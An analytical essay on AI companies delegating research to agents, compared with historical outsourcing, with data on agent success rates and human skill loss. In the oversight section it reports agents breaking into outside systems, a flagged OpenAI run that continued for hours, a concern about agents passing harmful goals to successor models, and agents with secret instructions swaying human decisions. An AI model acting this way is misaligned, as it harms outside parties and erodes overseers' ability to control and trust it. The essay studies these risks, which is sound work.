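In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) shows that the agents still perform unevenly. It estimates how often they complete a task without human help, as EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

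| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate also depended on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

The time this saves depends on how quickly people can tell a success from a failure. Suppose a researcher gives agents 100 tasks that would each take a person three hours, or 300 hours in all. The agents complete 46, and the researcher has to redo the other 54, which takes 162 hours. If checking each result takes an hour, the total is 262 hours and the saving is only 38. If each check takes half an hour, the saving is 88 hours. At a success rate of 25%, a researcher who needs an hour per check would lose 25 hours by using agents.

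Even a manager who cares only about speed therefore benefits from being able to judge the work. But skipping the checks would seem to save even more time until somebody found the errors.

### What people still decide

People at OpenAI still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. In its November report, the company described humans as "still central to AI development", according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). At Anthropic, too, people choose the overall direction, and senior staff make the most important decisions about training and release.

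Agents have begun to make some research decisions. In April 2026 Anthropic published the results of a project on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers scored each method on a scale from 0%, the weak model's own performance, to 100%, the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two people reached 23% in about a week. A group of agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring. Their method also didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

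Anthropic also compared its models' judgement with its researchers'. It found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. The best model in November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and the best one in April 2026 did so 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

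These results suggest that the April model was still a weaker judge than the researchers. It would do better than they did on 64% of the decisions that were wrong turns and on 20% of the rest. At those rates, it would do better on half of all decisions only if about 68% of them were wrong turns, and good researchers are presumably wrong less often than that. But the gap may have narrowed since April.

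### Why each remaining human step is harder to keep

When a company speeds up one part of a process, the parts it hasn't sped up limit the overall pace. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Suppose a research project has ten tasks that must be done in order. Each takes a person 10 hours and an agent 1 hour, so every task the company hands over saves 9 hours.

| Tasks handed to agents | Hours per project | Projects per 1,000 hours | Projects gained by the latest step |
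|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10.0 | – |
| 1 | 91 | 11.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 55 | 18.2 | 2.6 |
| 8 | 28 | 35.7 | 8.7 |
| 9 | 19 | 52.6 | 16.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 100.0 | 47.4 |

The first step adds one project and the last adds 47, although each step saves 9 hours. This growing gain is real, whereas in the example based on Douglas Aircraft, outsourcing seemed more worthwhile at each step only because of how accountants spread overhead.

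Pistillo and colleagues say that each further step a company hands over speeds up the work more than the last. This is true when the steps are about the same size, as in the table, but a company may hand over its biggest tasks first. Keeping a human step that takes only a few minutes also adds little delay. The pressure to speed up is strongest on slow, careful work, and a company can relieve it by letting reviewers approve things faster, without removing anyone.

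Whether a company gains by handing over the last task depends on how much harm the person doing it was preventing. Suppose the tenth task is a review in which people find every bad project. If a bad project is merely worthless, the company gains by handing over the review unless more than 47% of its projects are bad. If each bad project that gets through destroys as much value as ten good ones create, the company loses once about 4% are bad. Managers would see the extra projects immediately but might not learn the share of bad ones for years.

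As Anthropic's staff produced more code, human code review began to hold the company back. An automated reviewer based on Claude now reads proposed changes before staff merge them. In a test on old code, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's public website. Engineers had missed all of those bugs, so adding the reviewer makes sense. But the test doesn't show how many bugs people catch that the software would miss, which Anthropic would need to know before removing the human reviewers.

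According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic also reports that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. An engineer can direct several sessions at once, leaving one waiting while attending to another, so this doesn't mean that projects could run five times as fast.

Competition adds to the pressure. Rivals of the American computer brands had to match the brands' costs or leave the business, and an AI company that keeps slow human checks could fall behind one that drops them. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but that pausing alone would mainly change who was ahead.

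### Steps and gains

The way AI companies are handing research work to AI agents clearly meets the first two of the four conditions for hollowing out. Claude went from suggesting snippets of code to writing whole files, running the code itself, and working for hours on a broad request.

The productivity gains are also visible, though their size is uncertain. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the rise in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with AI as without it. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

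Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the independent AI evaluator METR, examined the eightfold figure by considering how work other than coding would limit output. If engineers used to spend half their time on other work, and each piece of code still needed as much of that work as before, even instant coding could only double their output. For output to rise eightfold, other work could have taken at most an eighth of their time. More plausibly, AI sped up the other work as well, or engineers now produce a lot of code that wasn't worth writing before. Anthropic reports some examples of such code, including a long-postponed clean-up in which Claude made more than 800 fixes.

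METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research had probably contributed. Anthropic gave METR extensive access but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster.

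### Whether the staff have lost an ability

In a February 2026 document about one of its models, Anthropic came closest to admitting a loss of ability. It warned that teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand", or rely on AI for tasks that affect whether its safety tests can be trusted. The warning describes a risk and gives no figure for how often this happens, although Pistillo and colleagues cite it as something companies have already reported.

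One employee wrote that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Another said that asking Claude for help had replaced many small favours between colleagues, which used to make people aware of one another's work. This could matter because, as Henderson and Clark found, a firm's architectural knowledge lies partly in its channels of communication. These are individual remarks, though, and nobody has measured whether Anthropic's engineers now understand its systems less well.

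The rate at which Anthropic's staff correct Claude, redirect it or take over from it has fallen steadily for a year. The company sees this as evidence that Claude's code works, but the rate would also fall if staff had stopped noticing mistakes. Anthropic's success rates may not help distinguish the two explanations, because the company uses Claude to judge which sessions succeeded and counts a session as a success only if the user didn't need to correct the agent.

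Better models probably account for most of the fall. Claude has also improved on a task where the results don't depend on how closely staff check its work. In it, Claude rewrites a program to run faster while still passing fixed tests. It made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast in April 2026. But staff may also have become less watchful.

Research on other programmers gives some reason to expect this. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they are approving when an agent repeatedly asks for permission. They also cite a study in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save time, but they don't give people practice at finding errors.

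A company can depend on AI for capacity or for knowledge. When Anthropic's staff read 50 of 100,000 flagged transcripts, the company depends on AI for capacity, because the same people could presumably judge others if they had time. A company depends on AI for knowledge if its engineers approve code they couldn't understand even with plenty of time. The published figures mostly concern volume, so they are much better evidence of dependence for capacity than for knowledge.

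The Finnish accountants discovered their loss of ability when they lost their software, but an AI company could check for such a loss by planting errors in its agents' work and seeing whether human reviewers catch them. The US Transportation Security Administration tests airport screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto their X-ray displays. Pistillo and colleagues recommend such tests and say that no AI company has published one for its human reviewers. Anthropic did not extensively evaluate the human part of its review, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work.

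### Harm and oversight

AI agents at these companies broke into outside organisations' computer systems in several incidents during 2026. According to the published accounts, the causes were the agents' behaviour and weak containment, which could have led to the same harm at a company whose engineers had kept all their skills.

One incident at OpenAI shows that oversight can be slow even when the monitoring software works. The software flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run did not stop for another two and a half hours. Staff may have had trouble understanding what the agent was doing, which would suggest a lack of skill, or they may have been waiting for permission to stop it.

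Pistillo and colleagues also worry about a surge of warnings. If an incident produced 5,000 warnings and people could read only 50 a week, reading them all would take 100 weeks. A company could move other engineers onto the job, as Boeing sent its own staff to struggling suppliers, but those engineers could help only if they still knew enough about the work.

Their greatest fear is that an agent with harmful goals could influence how the company trains and tests the next model, which might then pass the same goals on. This could happen even if people kept their skills, but people who no longer understood the research would be less likely to notice.

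The companies say they are keeping control in several ways. At Anthropic, software screens every action by agents on its main platform before it goes ahead. In August 2026 the software screened more than a billion actions and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000. These figures don't show how many harmful actions it let through. AI monitors may also miss the same problems as the agents they check, much as Thales's auditors and the battery maker GS Yuasa both missed the danger of loose debris.

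Anthropic also plans to have outside evaluators work inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk assessors. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but disagreed about whether the models had crossed its early-warning threshold, finding it plausible that they already had. OpenAI has begun to publish regular reports on unexpected behaviour by its models.

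Anthropic is considering a rule that people must review and approve certain decisions, but has not said which ones. Such a rule would keep the final decision with a person, who might still depend on agents for the evidence. Agents already help to create safety tests and summarise and analyse the results. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people whose AI agent had secret instructions to favour one option chose that option 86% of the time. They don't report how often people would have chosen it anyway, so it is unclear how much the agents swayed them. Pistillo and colleagues suggest testing the people who approve major decisions by giving them deliberately flawed proposals.

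## What the cases share, and how far they apply to AI

No published test shows whether staff at AI companies can still judge their agents' work. The older cases suggest where a loss of that ability might appear and who might notice it first.

| Organisation | What it delegated | Visible gain | Ability it lost | Who noticed | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American laptop brands | Manufacturing, then much of the design | Lower costs, fewer assets | Probably laptop engineering, with no proven harm | Outside researchers | No known attempt |
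| Boeing (787) | Detailed design and assembly of whole sections | Lower expected development cost | Little sign of lost skill, but poor oversight of suppliers | One of its engineers, before the project began | Took work back and bought factories |
| Fiat | Design of most components | Less money tied up in development | Writing specifications, judging prices | Suppliers, outside researchers, then managers | Largely, from 2005 |
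| Toyota | Design or production of many components | Extra capacity | None known | – | – |
| Finnish accounting firm | Fixed-asset accounting | Time saved | Doing this accounting by hand | Clients and the tax office, once the program had gone | Mostly, in about two years |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Much of their coding, some review and research choices | More code, faster research | Unknown | A few staff have voiced doubts | – |

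Toyota is here for comparison, because it kept its abilities.

The people who noticed a problem were rarely the ones who had decided to delegate. Hart-Smith worked in a Boeing research unit, and his views differed greatly from those of the company's leaders, according to The Seattle Times. Fiat's suppliers saw that the specifications were vague because they had to design parts from them. An AI agent may be less likely to report a problem. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) warns that agents may be reluctant to challenge a request because they tend to please users and follow instructions. An agent may fill the gaps in a vague specification with plausible guesses, so the firm would not get the redesign bill that a supplier eventually sends.

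The firms recovered using knowledge that had survived somewhere else. Fiat hired people with the missing skills and paid suppliers to teach it. Boeing bought factories whose workers still knew the job, and the program's maker helped the accountants. A company that delegates to AI might find nobody to hire if its competitors have delegated the same work.

### Why sensible steps added up badly

The self-torturer comes from a puzzle the philosopher Warren Quinn published in 1990. *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1994) describes a man wearing a device that passes electric current through his body at any of 1,001 settings, from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may try them all, and must then either stay where he was or move up one setting for $10,000. He can never move back down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always has a reason to take the money. At the top he has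 $10 million and would gladly give it all up to return to 0.

This man can feel in advance how bad the top setting is, so he doesn't lack information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes his preferences as a loop. He prefers setting 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, but he also prefers 0 to 1,000. He couldn't work out where to stop by studying the next step more closely.

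A firm that values everything in money can't have preferences like these. Let *V*(*k*) be what the firm can expect to be worth after *k* steps, with all later costs included. The total change over *n* steps is the sum of the changes at each step:

*V*(*n*) − *V*(0) = [*V*(1) − *V*(0)] + [*V*(2) − *V*(1)] + … + [*V*(*n*) − *V*(*n* − 1)]

If the effects of a series of steps add up to a loss, at least one step must have had a negative effect. Bad luck aside, a firm that ended up worse off by delegating must have taken at least one step that was a mistake at the time, and complete accounts would have shown which. In the ten-task example it was the sixth step, and in the overhead example it was the first.

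Most of the outsourcing failures seem to involve costs that managers left out, but better accounting would not necessarily have shown them where to stop outsourcing.

Accounting matters most in Hart-Smith's history of Douglas. Besides the misplaced overhead, Hart-Smith criticised aircraft companies for making each department minimise its own costs. Managers praised the tooling department for spending little on tools, though better tools could have saved far more in production. The company could have found such costs in its own records. The pressure to ignore them was widespread because, according to BCG's *Value Chain Reintegration*, makers of capital equipment increasingly judged themselves by return on net assets from the 1980s and began shedding assets to improve it.

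Fiat could also have found its missing costs by tracing redesigns and delays back to vague specifications. A reader's comment on the MIT Sloan Management Review article about Fiat describes an energy distributor that did something similar after outsourcing its engineering. Only its high spending on high-voltage cables and transformers led it to discover that it needed to take back the work on them.

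Boeing's accountants would have had a harder job, because they would have had to predict that suppliers would deliver unfinished sections and how much it would cost to finish them. The Finnish accounting firm had no cost to record as long as the program worked. Better accounting could therefore have shown Fiat, and probably Douglas, where to stop, but Boeing needed a better forecast and the accounting firm needed a test.

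Managers may also ignore a small loss that they can see. Voorhoeve and Binmore (2005), in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, argue that the self-torturer makes this mistake too. If every setting felt exactly like the one before, setting 1,000 would be as painless as setting 0, but in the story it is painful. Some steps must therefore make the pain slightly worse or more frequent. In their example, one step raises the chance of slight discomfort from 18% to 19%. People often treat such similar values as equal and decide by whatever differs more, in this case the money. A manager who compares outsourcing five tasks with outsourcing six may likewise think that the firm would keep about the same knowledge either way, and see a clear saving in outsourcing the sixth.

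Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, reply that looking harder for a hidden harm doesn't always help. Suppose each cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer. A smoker then faces the same choice every time, and no particular cigarette marks the point at which to stop. If each delegated task added the same small risk of disaster, a company that took the risk into account would reach the same decision at every step, so if it wanted to stop halfway, it would have to set a limit in some other way.

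Even a firm with perfect accounts may keep too little skill, because other people get some of the benefit. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) points out that workers can take their skills to another employer. Suppose a year of practice costs a firm 10 and is worth 8 to the firm and 6 to the worker's later employers. The practice is worth 14 in total, more than it costs, but the firm would lose 2 by paying for it. Still, workers may leave a job that teaches them little, which gives the firm some reason to pay.

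*Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), a catalogue of possible harms from AI agents at work, suggests another reason why a firm's accounts may miss its loss of ability. About 91% of the financial losses it lists come from agents that fully automate a task. When agents assist people instead, the harm falls mostly on the workers, who gradually lose their professional judgement.

The usual measure of AI's benefit, the difference between people's performance with and without it, can make a loss of skill look like a gain. In an example from *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems*, people score 90 with AI and 80 without it, and later 85 with it and 70 without. AI's apparent contribution has risen from 10 to 15, although both scores have fallen. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, uses the term "capability masking" for a related error, in which managers see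 plausible AI output and conclude that AI has replaced the ability behind it. Rohde offers no new data on how often this happens, but cites a 2025 trial by METR in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI while believing that it had sped them up. AI tools have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current ones, but the trial is still a reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI helps them.

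### The case that firms won't be able to stop

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the worry from single firms to whole societies. They argue that economies and governments have served people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people's work. A state that depends on taxing its citizens' labour has a reason to listen to them, and that reason would weaken if the state could live on taxes from AI companies' profits. People could lose their influence this way without any AI system trying to take power. Companies that gained from replacing workers could also use their growing wealth to influence the laws that might have restrained them.

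Kulveit and colleagues base much of this argument on competition. They expect companies that keep strict human oversight to fall behind those that give AI more control, perhaps until they can no longer compete. They also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which companies and workers stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over. A skill could then decline before AI was able to replace it, whereas in the outsourcing cases skills declined after firms delegated the work.

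A careful firm can be in trouble even if dropping human checks is dangerous. Suppose ten rivals drop their checks and each then has a 5% chance per year of a ruinous failure. After ten years, about six of them would still be in business, and the careful firm would have spent the decade competing against cheaper rivals.

The outsourcing record partly supports this argument. Many computer makers that refused to outsource left the business, though they had other disadvantages too. Murray and colleagues found that firms facing strong competition could outsource more than others without harm, which suggests that restraint hurts such firms more. But carmakers that knew more about their components got better ones, and Fujitsu's own research helped it when disk-drive technology changed. Keeping human skill can therefore be a competitive advantage if AI sometimes fails in ways that only skilled people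 can fix. Kulveit and colleagues reason from incentives and don't estimate how large the penalty for caution would be.

Their scenario also goes well beyond anything in the outsourcing record. American brands lost the ability to engineer laptops when they gave up that work, but Taiwanese engineers learned to do it, so people as a whole still had the ability.

### The case that this is ordinary management

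In *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, the software engineer Diomidis Spinellis (2026) says much of the alarm about delegating to AI is a moral panic. Managers delegate because they lack the time or expertise to do everything, and firms outsource for similar reasons. In Spinellis's view, a firm can outsource sensibly if its own staff still know enough to specify what they want, fit the supplier's work into the whole, judge how good it is and switch to another supplier if necessary. The same principle applies to AI agents, though they need tighter technical controls because they work very fast and can be wrong in convincing ways.

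Spinellis's examples include Barings, a British bank that collapsed in 1995. Its trader Nick Leeson effectively controlled both the trading and the office that processed the trades, which let him hide enormous losses. The inquiry found that managers had failed to understand the work, separate the two jobs and act on warnings, but it didn't blame delegation itself.

Spinellis's four requirements describe the earlier cases well. Fiat had trouble specifying its parts. Boeing struggled to integrate the 787 and to assess its suppliers, and the accounting firm couldn't replace its program. Dell and HP could replace any one supplier, which may be part of why nobody has shown that they suffered.

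But a firm that meets these requirements today can fail them later because of what it has since delegated. Fiat would presumably have met them in the late 1980s, when it still designed most of each car. Spinellis accepts that professionals who delegate all their analysis may lose the ability to judge it. So the disagreement with Kulveit and colleagues is mostly about whether managers who see the danger will be free to act on it.

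Spinellis also insists that managers must never delegate accountability. This rule protects a firm only if the accountable person can still judge the work. Tomašev and colleagues warn of a "moral crumple zone", in which an organisation keeps someone in the process to take the blame but gives them no real control.

### How AI differs from a supplier

AI can teach as well as do the work. Fiat had to write special contracts to get suppliers to share what they knew, but anyone can ask an AI system to explain its answer. How much people learn can depend on how the AI helps them. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* describes a field experiment in which students who had used an ordinary GPT-4 interface later did worse without it than students who had never had it. A tutoring version of the same model, with guidance from teachers, largely avoided the problem. A company might therefore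 partly preserve its staff's skills by changing how they use AI, without reducing how much work it does.

Losing a skill may also not matter if AI remains available and does the work better. People stopped calculating square roots by hand and suffered little for it. *Managing the Human Fallback* treats the skilled worker as a reserve for when AI fails. If keeping that worker in practice costs $50,000 a year, and each failure the worker fixes would otherwise cost $10,000, the expense is worthwhile when AI fails 20 times a year. The expense is no longer worthwhile if AI improves and fails only four times, unless the remaining failures are much more serious than the ones eliminated.

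Availability depends partly on the supplier's own plans. In 2025 Anthropic introduced a coding agent, Claude Code, while also selling its models to the maker of Cursor, a rival coding tool. The same year another coding company, Windsurf, said Anthropic had cut off most of its direct access to Claude with less than five days' notice, while OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf. The laptop makers had to be more careful, because a few big brands could have ruined them by withholding orders. An AI company with many customers has less to fear from any one of them. But competing with a customer doesn't show that the supplier learned the business from it, as ASUS supposedly did from Dell.

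Customers can protect themselves by switching between AI companies, much as the computer brands switched between factories. Using a second model to catch the first one's mistakes works less well. Tomašev and colleagues warn of a "cognitive monoculture", in which many agents depend on the same few models or similar safety training. Suppose one model misses 100 errors, and a second model that normally misses 10% of errors checks its work. If their mistakes are unrelated, the second model catches about 90 of them. If similar training makes it miss 60 of the same errors, it catches at most 40.

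AI also changes faster than any supplier in the older cases. Fiat could use one template for about ten years, but an AI company may replace its model within months. Spinellis notes that the company can also change the model's behaviour or price without telling its customers. What people have learned about a model's weaknesses may soon be out of date. Brusoni and Prencipe's rule is that a company should keep work in-house or very close when the technology involved changes quickly and interacts unpredictably with everything else. Few companies can build their own leading AI model, so most would have to follow this rule by keeping people who understand the work.

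AI can also influence what a company delegates next. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* observes that agents suggest next steps and take the initiative, which leads workers to hand over their judgement faster. Suppliers made suggestions too. In Christensen's story, ASUS proposed each new step to Dell, but Dell's managers still had to agree. If an AI company came to delegate the choice of which tasks people should keep, it would no longer decide for itself when to stop delegating.

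### A model in which better AI leaves people with less skill

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, describe this kind of dependence with two equations. *H* is people's skill and *D* is the share of work they delegate, both on a scale from 0 to 1. *K* is the AI's skill. The first equation gives the rate at which people's skill changes:

d*H*/d*t* = *α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *βHD*

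The part before the minus sign represents learning, and *α* sets its speed. People learn only from work they still do, hence 1 − *D*, and experts have less left to learn, hence 1 − *H*. Learning also builds on existing skill, as Cohen and Levinthal argued. The small number *ε*, set at 0.01, lets complete beginners start learning. The part after the minus sign represents forgetting. *β* sets its speed, and forgetting increases as people delegate more.

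If people always delegate the same share of their work, their skill settles where learning and forgetting balance. Solving the equation for that point gives these values:

| Share of work delegated | Skill if *α* = *β* | Skill if *α* = 4*β* |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 40% | 0.35 | 0.84 |
| 60% | 0.02 | 0.63 |
| 80% | 0.00 | 0.10 |

People who learn quickly and forget slowly can delegate much more before their skill collapses. In the right-hand column, raising delegation from 60% to 80% damages skill far more than raising it from 20% to 40%.

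The second equation gives the rate at which delegation changes:

d*D*/d*t* = *γ*(*K* − *H*)(1 − *D*)*D* + *δD*(1 − *D*)*D̄*

People delegate more when the AI is better than they are, and *γ* sets how strongly they respond to the difference. They also copy others, where *D̄* is the average share delegated and *δ* is the strength of social pressure. Together the equations form a loop in which delegating reduces people's skill, which makes the AI look better by comparison, so they delegate more. If *K* is below 1, people can end up with either full skill and no delegation or no skill and complete delegation, depending on where they start.

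Park and colleagues then simulated 100 people whose behaviour varied at random. Average skill stayed above 0.80 when *K* was below 0.80, but fell to 0.59 at a *K* of 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and 0.05 at 0.95. They call this the enrichment paradox, because a better AI leaves people with much less skill. Skill fell fastest at a *K* of about 0.85, or between 0.82 and 0.92 under other assumptions.

This threshold comes from the simulation, where random variation pushes some simulated people into dependence before *K* reaches 1. In the equations, the outcome with full skill disappears only when *K* reaches 1. The simulated people also never look ahead. They compare the AI's present skill with their own, as a manager might compare two prices, and none of them sets a limit or tests what they can still do.

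The evidence for the model is thin, and Park and colleagues call its threshold "a model-derived hypothesis". They set each forgetting rate to match a single result from one of four studies, including the Polish colonoscopy study, so the match doesn't test the model. They also fitted the first equation to mathematics scores from 15 countries, with internet access as a proxy for delegation, but scores can fall for many other reasons. To estimate *K*, they divided AI's exam scores by those of human experts, which gives 0.86 for GPT-4 in March 2023. By that measure AI passed the threshold more than three years ago, though exam scores probably overstate how much of a job AI could do.

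Their most alarming claim is that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. The first equation doesn't imply this in general. If people stop delegating completely, their skill rises from 0 to 0.5 in about 4.6/*α*. If they delegate everything, it falls from 1 to 0.01 in about 4.6/*β*. When the two rates are equal, regaining half the skill takes about as long as losing nearly all of it. Recovery takes centuries only if learning is extremely slow. The learning rate fitted to the mathematics scores is 0.013. If that is a yearly rate, regaining half the skill would take about 350 years, yet children learn mathematics from scratch in about a decade of school.

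In this model, people stay dependent mainly because the AI is still better than they are, so they have no reason to stop using it. The Finnish accountants relearned their work, but only after the firm took the program away.

### How a company could keep its abilities

The most direct safeguard is to do some of the work without AI. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that work with AI, recommends scheduling regular periods of human-only work for any type of task a team delegates heavily. It also has teams classify every task by how much AI they will use, so that they delegate only by choice. The FAA already recommends that airline pilots fly manually more often when their workload is low.

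Park and colleagues simulated such a rule with *K* at 0.90.

| Share of work people must do without AI | Average skill |
|---|---|
| None | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.22 |
| 20% | 0.31 |
| 30% | 0.42 |
| 40% | 0.53 |

Park and colleagues recommend working without AI 20% of the time, or one day a week, and say that this preserves 92% more skill. That is correct relative to the baseline of 0.16, but people would still have less than a third of full skill. They also estimate that people lose about 20% of their output on the days without AI, which would be right if AI raised output by a quarter. If AI makes someone four times as productive, they lose three quarters of that day's output, or 15% of the week's, and the loss grows as AI improves.

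The kind of practice matters as well as the amount. A company could borrow the idea of Fiat's template cars by having its staff occasionally carry out a whole project without AI. Easy, familiar tasks would be poor practice for supervising AI. Mitchell and colleagues report that experts rely too much on AI especially in work slightly outside their expertise, such as when an experienced programmer uses an unfamiliar language.

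Practice also helps most when people once had the skill. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which is about medical training, says that the remedy for a lost skill is, in principle, simply to bring back the practice that AI displaced. But newcomers have no earlier practice to bring back, and companies are likely to give AI first the narrow, repetitive tasks that junior staff usually learn from. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev and colleagues suggest software that tracks what each junior can do, assigns tasks just beyond that level, and gradually withdraws AI's help. They also suggest occasionally giving people work that AI could have done more efficiently. The paper doesn't test either suggestion.

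A company could instead retain a few experts to check AI's work, but they would have to take part in ordinary projects. At Fiat, the knowledge of specialists in the research centres didn't reach the teams that needed it. Tomašev and colleagues would also have these experts write down their reasons, or imagine how a plan might fail, before approving it. Too many such requests would lead people to approve everything automatically, so the system should make approval harder only when a task is important or its outcome is uncertain.

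Using several AI companies protects a firm against price rises and the sudden withdrawal of a service. Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents regularly save their unfinished work in a standard form so that another agent can take over. This would make switching easier, but it wouldn't preserve the firm's own skills.

These safeguards cost money, so competition may discourage companies from using them. Tomašev and colleagues expect agents in a competitive market to skip expensive checks unless rules prevent it. They propose compulsory checks for tasks such as financial transactions and handling health data. A similar rule requiring practice without AI would stop companies from undercutting one another by neglecting their skills, though it wouldn't protect them from competitors in countries without the rule.
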